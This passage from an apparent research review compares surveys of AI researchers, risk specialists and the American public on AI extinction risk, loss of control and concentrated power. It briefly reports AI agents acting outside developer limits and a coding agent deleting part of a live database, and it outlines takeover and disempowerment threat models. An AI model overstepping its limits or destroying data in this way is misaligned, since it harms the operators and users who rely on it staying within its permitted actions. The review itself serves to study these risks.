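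The survey is also old for such a fast-changing field. Researchers answered it two years before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set. Those incidents may have led some researchers to rank loss of control higher among their concerns, but only a new survey could show whether they did.

### How 100 researchers could give both results

The same people could produce both the UCL result and the one from Grace and colleagues. Suppose 100 researchers all think it 90% likely that fake videos made with AI will seriously damage elections, but disagree about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. When asked for their greatest worry, each names whichever of the two harms they think more likely.

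| Number of researchers | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of damage from fake videos | Greatest worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 90% | Fake videos |
| 20 | 5% | 90% | Fake videos |
| 37 | 10% | 90% | Fake videos |
| 3 | 95% | 90% | Catastrophe |

If these 100 people estimate the probability of a catastrophe in one survey, their median answer is 5%, and 40 of them answer 10% or more. If they give their biggest worry in another survey, three of them name a catastrophe.

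The example depends on people worrying most about whatever harm is most likely. Suppose they also considered how bad each harm would be, and thought extinction 100 times worse than fake videos damaging elections. Even a 1% chance of extinction would then outweigh a 90% chance of that damage, and all 100 researchers would name a catastrophe.

If researchers really believe the 5% or 10% chance of extinction reported in the probability surveys, the UCL result implies that most of them don't let the scale of the disaster decide what worries them most.

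There are two plausible reasons for this. One is that people tend to worry most about what is close, familiar and already happening. A smoker may accept that he has a one-in-ten chance of lung cancer and still worry most about the rent. The other is that many researchers don't put much faith in their own probability estimates. Only the second would be a reason to doubt the probability surveys. We can't tell from these two surveys which explanation is right, because the two questions were put to different samples.

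### Enthusiasm and concern together

Work by Luye Bao, a communication researcher, suggests that researchers who are enthusiastic about AI also see danger in it. For *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists at US institutions in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely AI was to have each of ten effects, including improving people's health and worsening inequality.

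The scientists rated the risks about the same as a sample of the US public had in 2020. For example, both groups gave AI displacing workers an average rating of about 5. The scientists were much more hopeful about the benefits, giving better health an average of 5.3, compared with the public's 4.0.

A later article by Bao and colleagues (2025) sorted people into profiles by their combination of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the largest group of scientists, 40.9%, were "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of scientists were simply positive, compared with 4.4% of the public, and 9.5% were sceptical, compared with 25.3% of the public.

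These shares depend on the statistical method. In the earlier dissertation, Bao put 21% of the scientists in a sceptical group, about twice the share in the article. But the ambivalent group was the largest in both, at about 41%, so this finding seems fairly reliable.

The study doesn't show how many scientists fear extinction or loss of control, because neither was among the effects they rated. Bao chose the list from effects that the media often mentioned at the time, and the risk the scientists considered most likely was that AI would give some people too much power. Still, the results suggest that the optimism in the UCL survey shouldn't be read as a lack of concern, since a researcher can believe both that AI's benefits exceed its risks and that the risks are serious.

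The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its own community for a report on the future of AI research. People who argue that fears about advanced AI are premature often cite the results. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, and 77% prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly.

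The sample was small and not very varied. The AAAI (2025) survey received 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students, and The Decoder reports that 53% of participants were from North America. The survey was done for a study that ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, so "current" approaches refers to those of that period.

The 76% is also weaker evidence about risk than it might seem. A researcher may doubt that bigger versions of current systems will lead to AGI and still expect someone to find a method that does, perhaps soon. The 77% is even harder to use as evidence that researchers are relaxed, because it shows that most would rather have AI with tolerable risks than the fastest route to AGI.

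### Whether unfamiliarity explains the split

Some people who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously think that those who don't simply haven't read the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this explanation on 111 people with a background in AI, about 10% of those he emailed. He asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. He then randomly assigned each person one of four short readings and asked about the statements again.

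Many didn't know the ideas. One was "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's summary gives the 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which doesn't match its own results.)

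People who knew the idea better were slightly less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Field concludes that the link between familiarity and concern is strong, but this correlation doesn't support that. Some comparisons look stronger. For example, 15% of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

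Even these differences don't show that learning about AI safety makes people worried, because people who are already worried may be more likely to read about it. About 9% of the sample, or around ten people, were AI safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. They presumably knew the vocabulary and chose the job because they were concerned, so they could account for a good part of the correlation.

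The readings were a better test because participants were assigned to them at random. One was by Stuart Russell on the danger of AI with the wrong goals, another was a dramatic account of the near future, and a third was an ordinary magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose a little afterwards, but not enough to rule out chance, and the different readings had similar effects. This is evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments, but it is weak, because the readings took only a few minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

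The answers in Field's survey fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control and turn off, and thought its dangers were overstated. Others expected advanced AI to act more like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself and gain control. This fits the UCL finding that people who think AGI is inevitable name existential risk more often. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will worry about the people who use it, as most of the UCL respondents did. So the split comes partly from a real disagreement about what AI will become, and not only from differences in wording.

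But many people share views with both camps. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible because a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

### Questions that would settle the matter

To settle the argument, researchers would have to ask the same people both kinds of question in one survey. They would ask the open question first, before any mention of extinction, and let respondents name three worries in order. Anyone who wrote "misuse" would then describe the worst outcome they had in mind. Two people would sort the answers independently, and the researchers would publish how often the two agreed.

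Next, everyone would go through a fixed list with separate items for loss of control, extinction, deliberate misuse and concentrated power. For each, they would say how likely it was by a given year and, separately, how bad it would be. They could give a range instead of a single number, or say they had no useful estimate. This would address much of the UCL team's objection to forecasts while still collecting them.

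Grace and colleagues' survey already combines probabilities with ratings of concern, so the main thing it lacks is an open-ended question. It could also test whether respondents take their own estimates seriously by asking each of them to divide $100 of research money among the listed harms. If the researchers who gave extinction a 10% chance spent almost nothing on preventing it, their estimates would look like idle guesses, and the UCL team would be right to give them little weight. If they spent $30 on it despite naming misinformation as their greatest worry, the 3% figure would be a poor guide to how seriously they take the danger.

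## How experts rate concentrated power against loss of control

Experts who rate concentrated power and loss of control in the same survey rate them about equally. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 specialists in AI risk judged 24 dangers in late 2025. On average, they gave concentrated power an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and AI pursuing its own goals about 17%.

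Many people think one risk, concentrated power or loss of control, clearly matters more. They disagree partly about facts, such as how hard it will be to make AI obey, and partly about remedies, because some of the obvious ways to keep AI under control would leave fewer people in charge of it.

### The case for putting concentrated power first

People who put concentrated power first can cite Forethought's point that obedient AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part in a coup. They can also point out that the motive is familiar, since people have attempted coups for thousands of years, whereas the fear that AI will take over a country by itself rests on predictions about how future systems will behave.

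A regime that relied on obedient AI could also last. Many dictatorships fall when the army changes sides or the ruler dies without a strong successor. Machines that obeyed the ruler would not change sides, and he could order them to obey his chosen heir. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be an existential catastrophe under the usual definition, even if everyone survived.

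Ordinary people could also lose power without a coup. Saeri and colleagues summarise an argument from *Gradual disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) that today's distribution of power depends on economies, states and cultures needing people's labour, thinking and consent. Dockers, for example, can win a pay rise by closing a port only while the port needs them. If AI replaces people in one role after another, strikes, consumers' choices and even votes may lose their force without anyone breaking a law or planning a takeover.

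The coup argument is weaker if no small group gets far ahead. If several governments and dozens of firms have AI of similar quality, a group that uses obedient AI to seize power will face others with comparable systems. That offers some protection against a company trying to seize power, but less against a head of state who already commands the country's only army.

### The case for putting loss of control first

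People who put loss of control first can argue that who owns AI matters only once someone can control it, since a coup leader's AI might turn on him. They can also argue that losing control would be worse than a dictatorship. Even a cruel dictator has some use for other people, and someone kinder might eventually replace him, whereas an AI whose goals have nothing to do with human welfare might have no reason to keep anyone alive.

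Loss of control can also happen without anyone intending harm. One specialist on Saeri and colleagues' panel recalled a story about a coding agent that deleted part of a company's live database while working through its own task list, and asked what would happen if an AI did this to a national database of air passengers. Another expected that by 2030 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours. A misaligned system with that ability could carry out a long and sophisticated attack on critical infrastructure. Unlike a coup, which has to be deliberate, either of these disasters could be caused accidentally by a well-meaning company.

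Companies also have too little incentive to prevent such accidents. A third panelist pointed out that a developer could earn trillions of dollars from AI that automates the whole economy, but would never have to pay for causing human extinction. Each developer therefore has a reason to hurry and spend too little on safety, and every rival's recklessness puts its own employees at risk.

Some panelists objected that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm comes from human values built into it. The panelist who told the database story replied that AI can take harmful actions nobody intended, whatever we call its reasons. That seems right, but the deleted database alone doesn't show that an AI could become impossible to switch off.

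### Whether central control makes people safer

The two sides disagree most sharply about whether to centralize AI development. Suppose a government that feared loss of control allowed only one closely guarded laboratory to build the most advanced AI. The engineers could take their time without a rival overtaking them, and inspectors would have only one building to watch. But whoever ran the laboratory would have AI that nobody else could match.

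A government that feared concentrated power might instead encourage many companies to publish their models. No single owner would dominate, but the companies would race each other, and nobody could withdraw a published model that turned out to be dangerous.

The specialists on the panel gave competition between developers or states a 16.6% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030, only slightly below their figure for concentrated power. One argued that only governments and regulators can efficiently stop a race, especially an international one. Another thought that developers could ease the competition themselves by setting up a jointly owned insurance company and using it to police each other. This would leave AI in the hands of several companies instead of one, though the leading developers might write rules that keep newcomers out.

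AI researchers more broadly seem to lean towards openness. In their 2024 survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that most respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source, though the survey didn't define the term. A majority also thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities.

Some precautions should reduce both dangers. An outside auditor who tests whom an AI obeys might discover that it is secretly loyal to the chief executive, and might also find that it resists being switched off. The main conflict is over how many organisations should have the most advanced AI. People who think control is very difficult may accept a small number for the sake of safety, while those who expect engineers to solve the problem will worry more about what the owners do afterwards.

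### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds and can change their answers after seeing the others' answers. They looked for people with either at least two years of relevant work (such as at an AI laboratory, government agency or think tank) or at least three substantial research contributions on AI risk and governance. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, although 79% were from Europe or North America. Most worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine worked at a company building the most advanced AI.

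The team invited 826 people, either directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. That suggests that about four in ten panelists came through the other two routes, a public self-nomination form and approaches through professional networks.

In September 2025 the panelists gave their first ratings and could explain their reasons. In October they saw charts of everyone's ratings, along with the anonymous comments and a summary of them, and could revise their answers. They did the same in November. The survey form contained their previous answers, which saved time but may have made them less likely to change their minds. In all, 214 panelists completed the three rounds.

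For each danger they knew about, panelists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they are doing but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately didn't specify which efforts, so one panelist may have imagined a few voluntary standards while another imagined strict laws.

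The panel rated two dangers related to loss of control. "AI misalignment" means AI acting against human goals or values. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI having abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or spreading copies of itself. These are the average results for the two, together with three others that bear on the comparison:

| Danger | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Chosen as a top-three concern |
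|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | no more than 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | no more than 21.6% |

Saeri and colleagues report a figure of 9% for misalignment, 8 points lower than under business as usual, so the business-as-usual figure was about 17%. Misalignment and competitive dynamics were not among the five most common top concerns, so neither can have exceeded 21.6%, the share for the fifth.

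The estimates are too uncertain to support a ranking. The 95% confidence interval for power centralization runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, which includes the estimates for all the other dangers in the table. Power centralization ranks second among top concerns, but only about five people separate it from dangerous capabilities. Its rank is still high, since each danger would have received about 12.5% if panelists had spread their three choices evenly over the list of 24.

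Mitigation lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe from power centralization by about two-fifths, to 11%, and from misalignment by nearly half, to 9%. That left power centralization as one of five dangers still above 10%. One panelist argued that "pragmatic mitigations target safety, not competition", and that antitrust cases move slowly. Another thought concentrated power was unusually persistent because the companies building AI are often the ones best placed to profit from it. Both explanations are plausible, but the panelists weren't asked which measures would work, and the two-point difference could easily be chance.

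### What the panel counted as a catastrophe

The headline figures sound like forecasts of millions of deaths or permanent tyranny, but the scale also counted less extreme outcomes as catastrophic. Its levels covered ten types of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor irregularities at most |
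| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

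On the financial measure, an event could count as catastrophic without killing anyone. One panelist calculated that the loss from a million software engineers earning $100,000 each being out of work for a year would reach the top level, even if society was flourishing overall. Another wrote that AI scams already exceeded a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, which is presumably $100 billion spread over five years.

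The threshold for catastrophe was much higher for harm to democracy. An authoritarian takeover of one country counted only as "severe" unless it became permanent or spread worldwide. So a panelist who expected AI to help a general seize power in one country could have given a low chance of catastrophe, while one who expected huge losses for investors could have given a high one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different types of harm at the same level may not be equally bad, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in seriousness to 100 million deaths than to one million.

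The description of power centralization was also very broad. It included the "unfair distribution of benefits" as well as the concentration of power itself, and panelists' comments show that they understood it differently. One imagined three AI companies selling personal data to a government that used it for surveillance. Another considered large companies forcing new AI laboratories out of business, and counted the losses to the new laboratories' investors and creditors. A third pointed out that 38% of the value of the S&P 500 share index is in its ten largest companies, which are now mostly AI companies. Only the first comes close to Forethought's worry, so the 18% can't be read as the chance of an AI-enabled coup.

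The categories for loss of control have similar problems. An AI that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon could count under dangerous capabilities, even though the terrorist would be in control throughout. Misalignment could include both the deleted database and an AI that wipes out humanity. Someone worried about losing control of AI might also have chosen "loss of human agency" or "multi-agent risks", which were also on the list. One panelist connected these two, arguing that we might lose track of millions of interacting AI agents while depending on them too heavily to switch them off. With so many categories to choose from, people worried about loss of control may have split their votes in the top-three question. People worried about power may have done the same, since they could also have chosen "inequality and unemployment" or "disinformation, surveillance and influence".

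Even with mitigations, all 24 dangers received at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, including exposure to toxic content and AI systems that are hard to explain. It is hard to believe that each of these has a one-in-twenty chance of killing a million people within five years. The low financial threshold must explain part of the high estimates, and people may also tend to put a few points in every box when they divide 100 points among five boxes. Forecasting tournaments that counted only much larger disasters, with around 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The Delphi figures are more useful for comparing dangers than for judging how likely any of them is.

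### How the choice of experts affected the ratings

People who study AI risk for a living may be more worried than other AI experts, and those who nominated themselves for the panel may be more worried still. This probably raised the estimates for both dangers, which would distort the percentages more than the comparison between them.

Panelists rated severity only in fields they said they knew, which matters more for the comparison. Of the 272 panelists, 80 claimed expertise in power centralization, 125 in misalignment and 120 in dangerous capabilities, so the 18% and the 17% come from partly different groups. If specialists in concentrated power are more pessimistic in general than specialists in misalignment, concentrated power would look worse even if a single group would have rated the two dangers equally.

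The question about top concerns avoids this problem because everyone could choose from the full list. The answers are some evidence that specialists weren't simply promoting their own subject. Nearly half of the panel claimed expertise in misalignment, but at most 21.6% put it among their top three concerns, so probably at least half of that group left it out. Some of them may have chosen dangerous capabilities instead.

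The panel also finished its work before the 2026 incidents involving AI agents, which could have made misalignment seem more urgent.

### What larger samples of AI researchers answered

AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in October 2023 seemed more concerned about rulers abusing AI than about AI with the wrong goals. The survey asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of the respondents, 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their population, and 71% did so for AI worsening economic inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain people.

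Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by the share of respondents who chose "extreme" concern. Authoritarian control came third and inequality fourth, while the two scenarios about AI with the wrong goals came seventh and tenth. In one, a powerful system causes a catastrophe because nobody set its goals correctly. In the other, AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in making decisions.

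That result shows more concern about concentrated power, but the scenario about authoritarian rulers covers something much more ordinary than a coup. Governments already use AI to watch their citizens, and a researcher can be very concerned about this without expecting AI to remove the last checks on anyone's power. The scenario closest to gradual disempowerment, in which automation leaves most people economically powerless, ranked only ninth. The thirty-year limit may also have lowered concern about AI with the wrong goals. Another question in the same survey, about extinction or disempowerment through people's inability to control AI, had no time limit, and 51% of those asked put the chance at 10% or more.

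When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers an open question about the one thing that worried them most, 3.9% of answers mentioned concentrated power and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control. Which worry is more common depends on which related answers are combined. The three categories about loss of control add up to 8.4%, before any allowance for overlap. Concentrated power and complaints about large technology companies add up to 6.0%, or 9.8% with inequality. Bao's survey can't show which worry is more common, because its list of risks included AI giving some people too much power but not loss of control.

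### Where AI safety leaders would put more resources

In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees, and 59 agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

These estimates are much higher than those of most AI researchers, as expected from people who chose to work on the problem. The question didn't specify whether machines or other people would do the disempowering, so it's unclear which danger the attendees had in mind. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

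The attendees did rate the two dangers differently when the organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each. On a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"), the average was +0.78 for takeovers by people using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, and −0.14 for takeovers by misaligned AI. Of the 59, 43 wanted more or much more effort on human takeovers.

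The respondents were judging where extra effort would help most, and this community already gives misaligned AI much more attention than human takeover. Someone could therefore consider misaligned AI the larger risk and still want the next researcher to work on coups. One respondent said that all the dangers deserved more support, so the answers reflected which seemed most neglected.

A critic who works in the field added that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, then recommended essays promoting work on human takeovers. One of the organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays and would have thought about these questions long before. That reply doesn't address how people were invited, so the result is better evidence about one influential group than about AI safety researchers in general.

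The attendees also chose up to three types of work that most needed significantly more money and people. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which placed tenth of fourteen. Political work could help against either danger, but it could also strengthen the institutions that some attendees feared. One attendee expected national security agencies to deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism in the near term, but thought the risk of an authoritarian state was more likely to come from those agencies.

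Attendees' views on how much to spend on the problem of misaligned AI depended on how soon they expected AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who saw at least an even chance of such AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. One possible reason is that people who expect such AI soon also expect engineers to have too little time to learn how to control it.

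## How worried the public is about losing control of AI

About half of Americans feel more concerned than excited about AI, and that share has barely changed since 2023. In the latest survey, conducted from 22 to 28 June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Of these, 52% felt more concerned than excited, 37% felt both equally and 9% felt more excited.

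In 2021, only 37% were more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that almost all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Since then, the share has risen from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fallen from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64, a split that the overall figure doesn't show.

Pew's question doesn't mention extinction or losing control of AI. A respondent could be "more concerned" because she expects to lose her job, or because her bank has replaced its staff with a chatbot. Far fewer polls ask about loss of control, and their results vary much more.

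### General unease

In 2026 polls, the share of Americans with a negative view of AI ranged from 39% to 80%, largely because the polls offered different answer choices.

The highest figure is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a phone survey of 1,397 adults conducted from 19 to 23 March. In it, 80% said they were concerned about AI (38% very and 42% somewhat). In a separate question, 35% said they were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% must have been both concerned and excited. Pew would presumably have counted many of these people as equally concerned and excited.

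The lowest figure is 39%, from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports a survey with Bentley University. That is the share who saw more harm than good from AI, while 9% saw more good and 52% chose a middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of each. Quinnipiac, which asked about harm and good in people's day-to-day lives and reports no middle answer, found that 55% saw more harm.

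In a survey of 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March, 42% expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years and 17% expected a positive one, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). The centre repeated the question between 16 June and 19 July with 1,320 adults, most of whom had also taken part in the spring. The share expecting a negative impact was 39%, a change small enough to be chance.

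Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that half of the adults surveyed described themselves as worried about AI. The share who said they were angry about it rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the latest survey, which ran from 5 July to 1 August 2026. That survey's 5,154 respondents came from an opt-in sample, so its size doesn't make it more reliable than the smaller polls.

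It isn't clear whether public unease about AI is still growing. The share of people who saw more harm than good in AI was 11 points higher in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll than in its April 2025 poll. Gallup's figure rose 8 points between 2025 and 2026, but only returned to about its 2023 level. Pew's figure hardly changed.

This unease probably comes more from fear of job losses than from fear of rogue machines. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup's figure for the next ten years was 79%. But only 30% of employed adults in Quinnipiac's March poll were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete.

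### Asking about extinction

When pollsters ask directly whether AI might wipe out humanity, the share of people who are worried ranges from 9% to 76%. The 76% figure comes from a 2023 poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a campaign group that wants tighter rules on AI. The 9% figure comes from Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that polled 2,444 adults, partly to check an earlier result from YouGov (2023).

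Three polls from 2026 fall in between. The first is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September release with almost the same title as the March one. The second, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, appears in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The third is a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, discussed in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

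| What people judged | Poll | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | AI Policy Institute (campaign group) | 2023 | 76% of voters said it could |
| Whether future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| The possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race | YouGov | April 2023 | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
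| The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | October 2026 | 33% said "high risk" |
| Whether humanity would go extinct because of AI | The Argument | May–June 2026 | 27% of voters said it was likely |
| Extinction from AI within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Extinction from AI within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 9% at least moderately likely |

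The highest shares come from the questions that are easiest to agree with. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can truthfully say that AI "could" threaten humanity "eventually", but not that it is likely to. A shorter deadline also lowered the share in Rethink Priorities' poll, from 22% when the period was fifty years to 9% when it was ten. As with the researchers' ratings, people who say they are "very concerned" may be responding more to how terrible extinction would be than to how likely it seems.

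Changes in opinion between 2023 and 2026 could explain some of the spread, but not the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and the ABC poll's 33%, because those two polls came out within weeks of each other. That gap more likely exists because many people see some risk, but not a high one. In another poll from September 2026, about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Someone with that view could easily be "somewhat concerned" in Quinnipiac's poll, but wouldn't count towards the ABC figure.

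### Asking about control

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). That doesn't mean they expect to lose control of it. Most people would presumably also call it very important to prevent meltdowns at nuclear power stations, including many who think a meltdown very unlikely.

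Two September polls asked more directly about losing control of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though even more worry about how people will use them. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. AI researchers also named malicious use and misuse much more often than alignment and control when O'Donovan and colleagues asked for their greatest worry.

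A third of the public is still a lot of people. The forced choice measures only which danger respondents worry about more, so some of the 52% may be nearly as worried about machines acting alone.

In the ABC poll, 62% saw a high risk of another kind of lost control, in which people can no longer make their own decisions without AI. That is nearly twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. The worry seems to be more about dependence, such as a driver who can no longer find her way without a phone, than about AI systems resisting shutdown. But it overlaps with what some specialists mean by gradual disempowerment, and a poll with questions only about extinction would not measure it.

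Fewer than one in ten adults in the Rutgers survey would let AI decide without supervision who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or which patient is treated first. More than a third would let it assist with hiring. These answers are about today's systems, so they are weak evidence of whether people think a much more capable AI would escape supervision.

All of these results are from the United States, where people seem unusually uneasy about AI. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of polls, finds that the American and British publics may both be more concerned than optimistic, but that results vary between surveys and many people feel both concern and optimism. These comparisons don't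 cover extinction or loss of control, so it would be risky to assume that a third of Britons or South Koreans also see a high risk of extinction.

### The public compared with AI experts

The public is much gloomier about AI than AI experts are, but the two groups want similar things from government. Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares an August 2024 survey of American adults with a survey of 1,013 AI experts that ended that October. The experts lived in the United States and had written for or presented at AI conferences.

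| View | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |
| Worry more that regulation won't go far enough than that it will go too far | 58% | 56% |

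The last two rows suggest that a lack of understanding isn't the only reason ordinary people want rules for the technology. The experts were over four times as likely as the public to be mainly excited, but they were just as worried about weak regulation.

The first four rows measure general mood, so we can't use them to determine which group is more afraid of catastrophe. In the AI Impacts surveys, many researchers expected good outcomes and still gave extinction a 5% or 10% chance. A typical American may well think worse of AI than a typical researcher does, but never have considered the possibility that worries the researcher most. To find out, a pollster would have to ask both groups the same question about extinction, with the same time frame and answer choices.

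### Is the concern firm?

People who want governments to slow AI down often cite polls in which large majorities favour caution. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026. In that poll, 55% said slowing development would be good and 13% said it would be bad.

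A memo from Public Citizen (2026), which campaigns for regulation, cites polls in which 77% of voters say the government should do more to regulate AI and 72% prefer slower development. The second figure comes from a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute. Campaigners can choose which polls to cite and which questions to pay for, so these figures deserve some suspicion, but independent polls broadly agree with them.

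Some of the independent questions also mention a possible downside of caution, so they test support for safety better than questions that ask about safety alone. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% said staying ahead was more important.

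Sceptics reply that very few people act as if they are afraid. Their best evidence is The Argument's poll, which ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27% of voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and didn't rank AI as a top issue.

About 2% of voters both thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and ranked AI as a top issue. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, compared with around one in eighteen of the other voters. Rounding makes both fractions rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made surprisingly little difference to people's political priorities.

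Some voters who say they are worried about AI may leave it out when asked about the most important issues because they could name only two, and someone who can't pay the rent may reasonably put that first. Others may think no politician can do anything about AI. But the omission also gives some reason to doubt that these voters are as worried as they say.

Jain argues that the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares it with abortion. Before Roe v. Wade was overturned, polls didn't show how badly that would hurt Republicans. The poll ended before the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents and the September warnings from AI company leaders, so the 6% may already be too low.

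### How extinction ranks against other worries

When people rate several risks, they usually put extinction below everyday harms. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 54% that it would increase economic inequality, while 33% saw a high risk of extinction. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

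In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to want the government to prioritise human control of AI as protecting workers, and both came well ahead of promoting innovation or competing with China. The earlier ranking therefore doesn't show that people care less about losing control of AI than about jobs. The two rankings differ partly because control covers many problems short of extinction, and partly because AP-NORC asked about importance, not likelihood.

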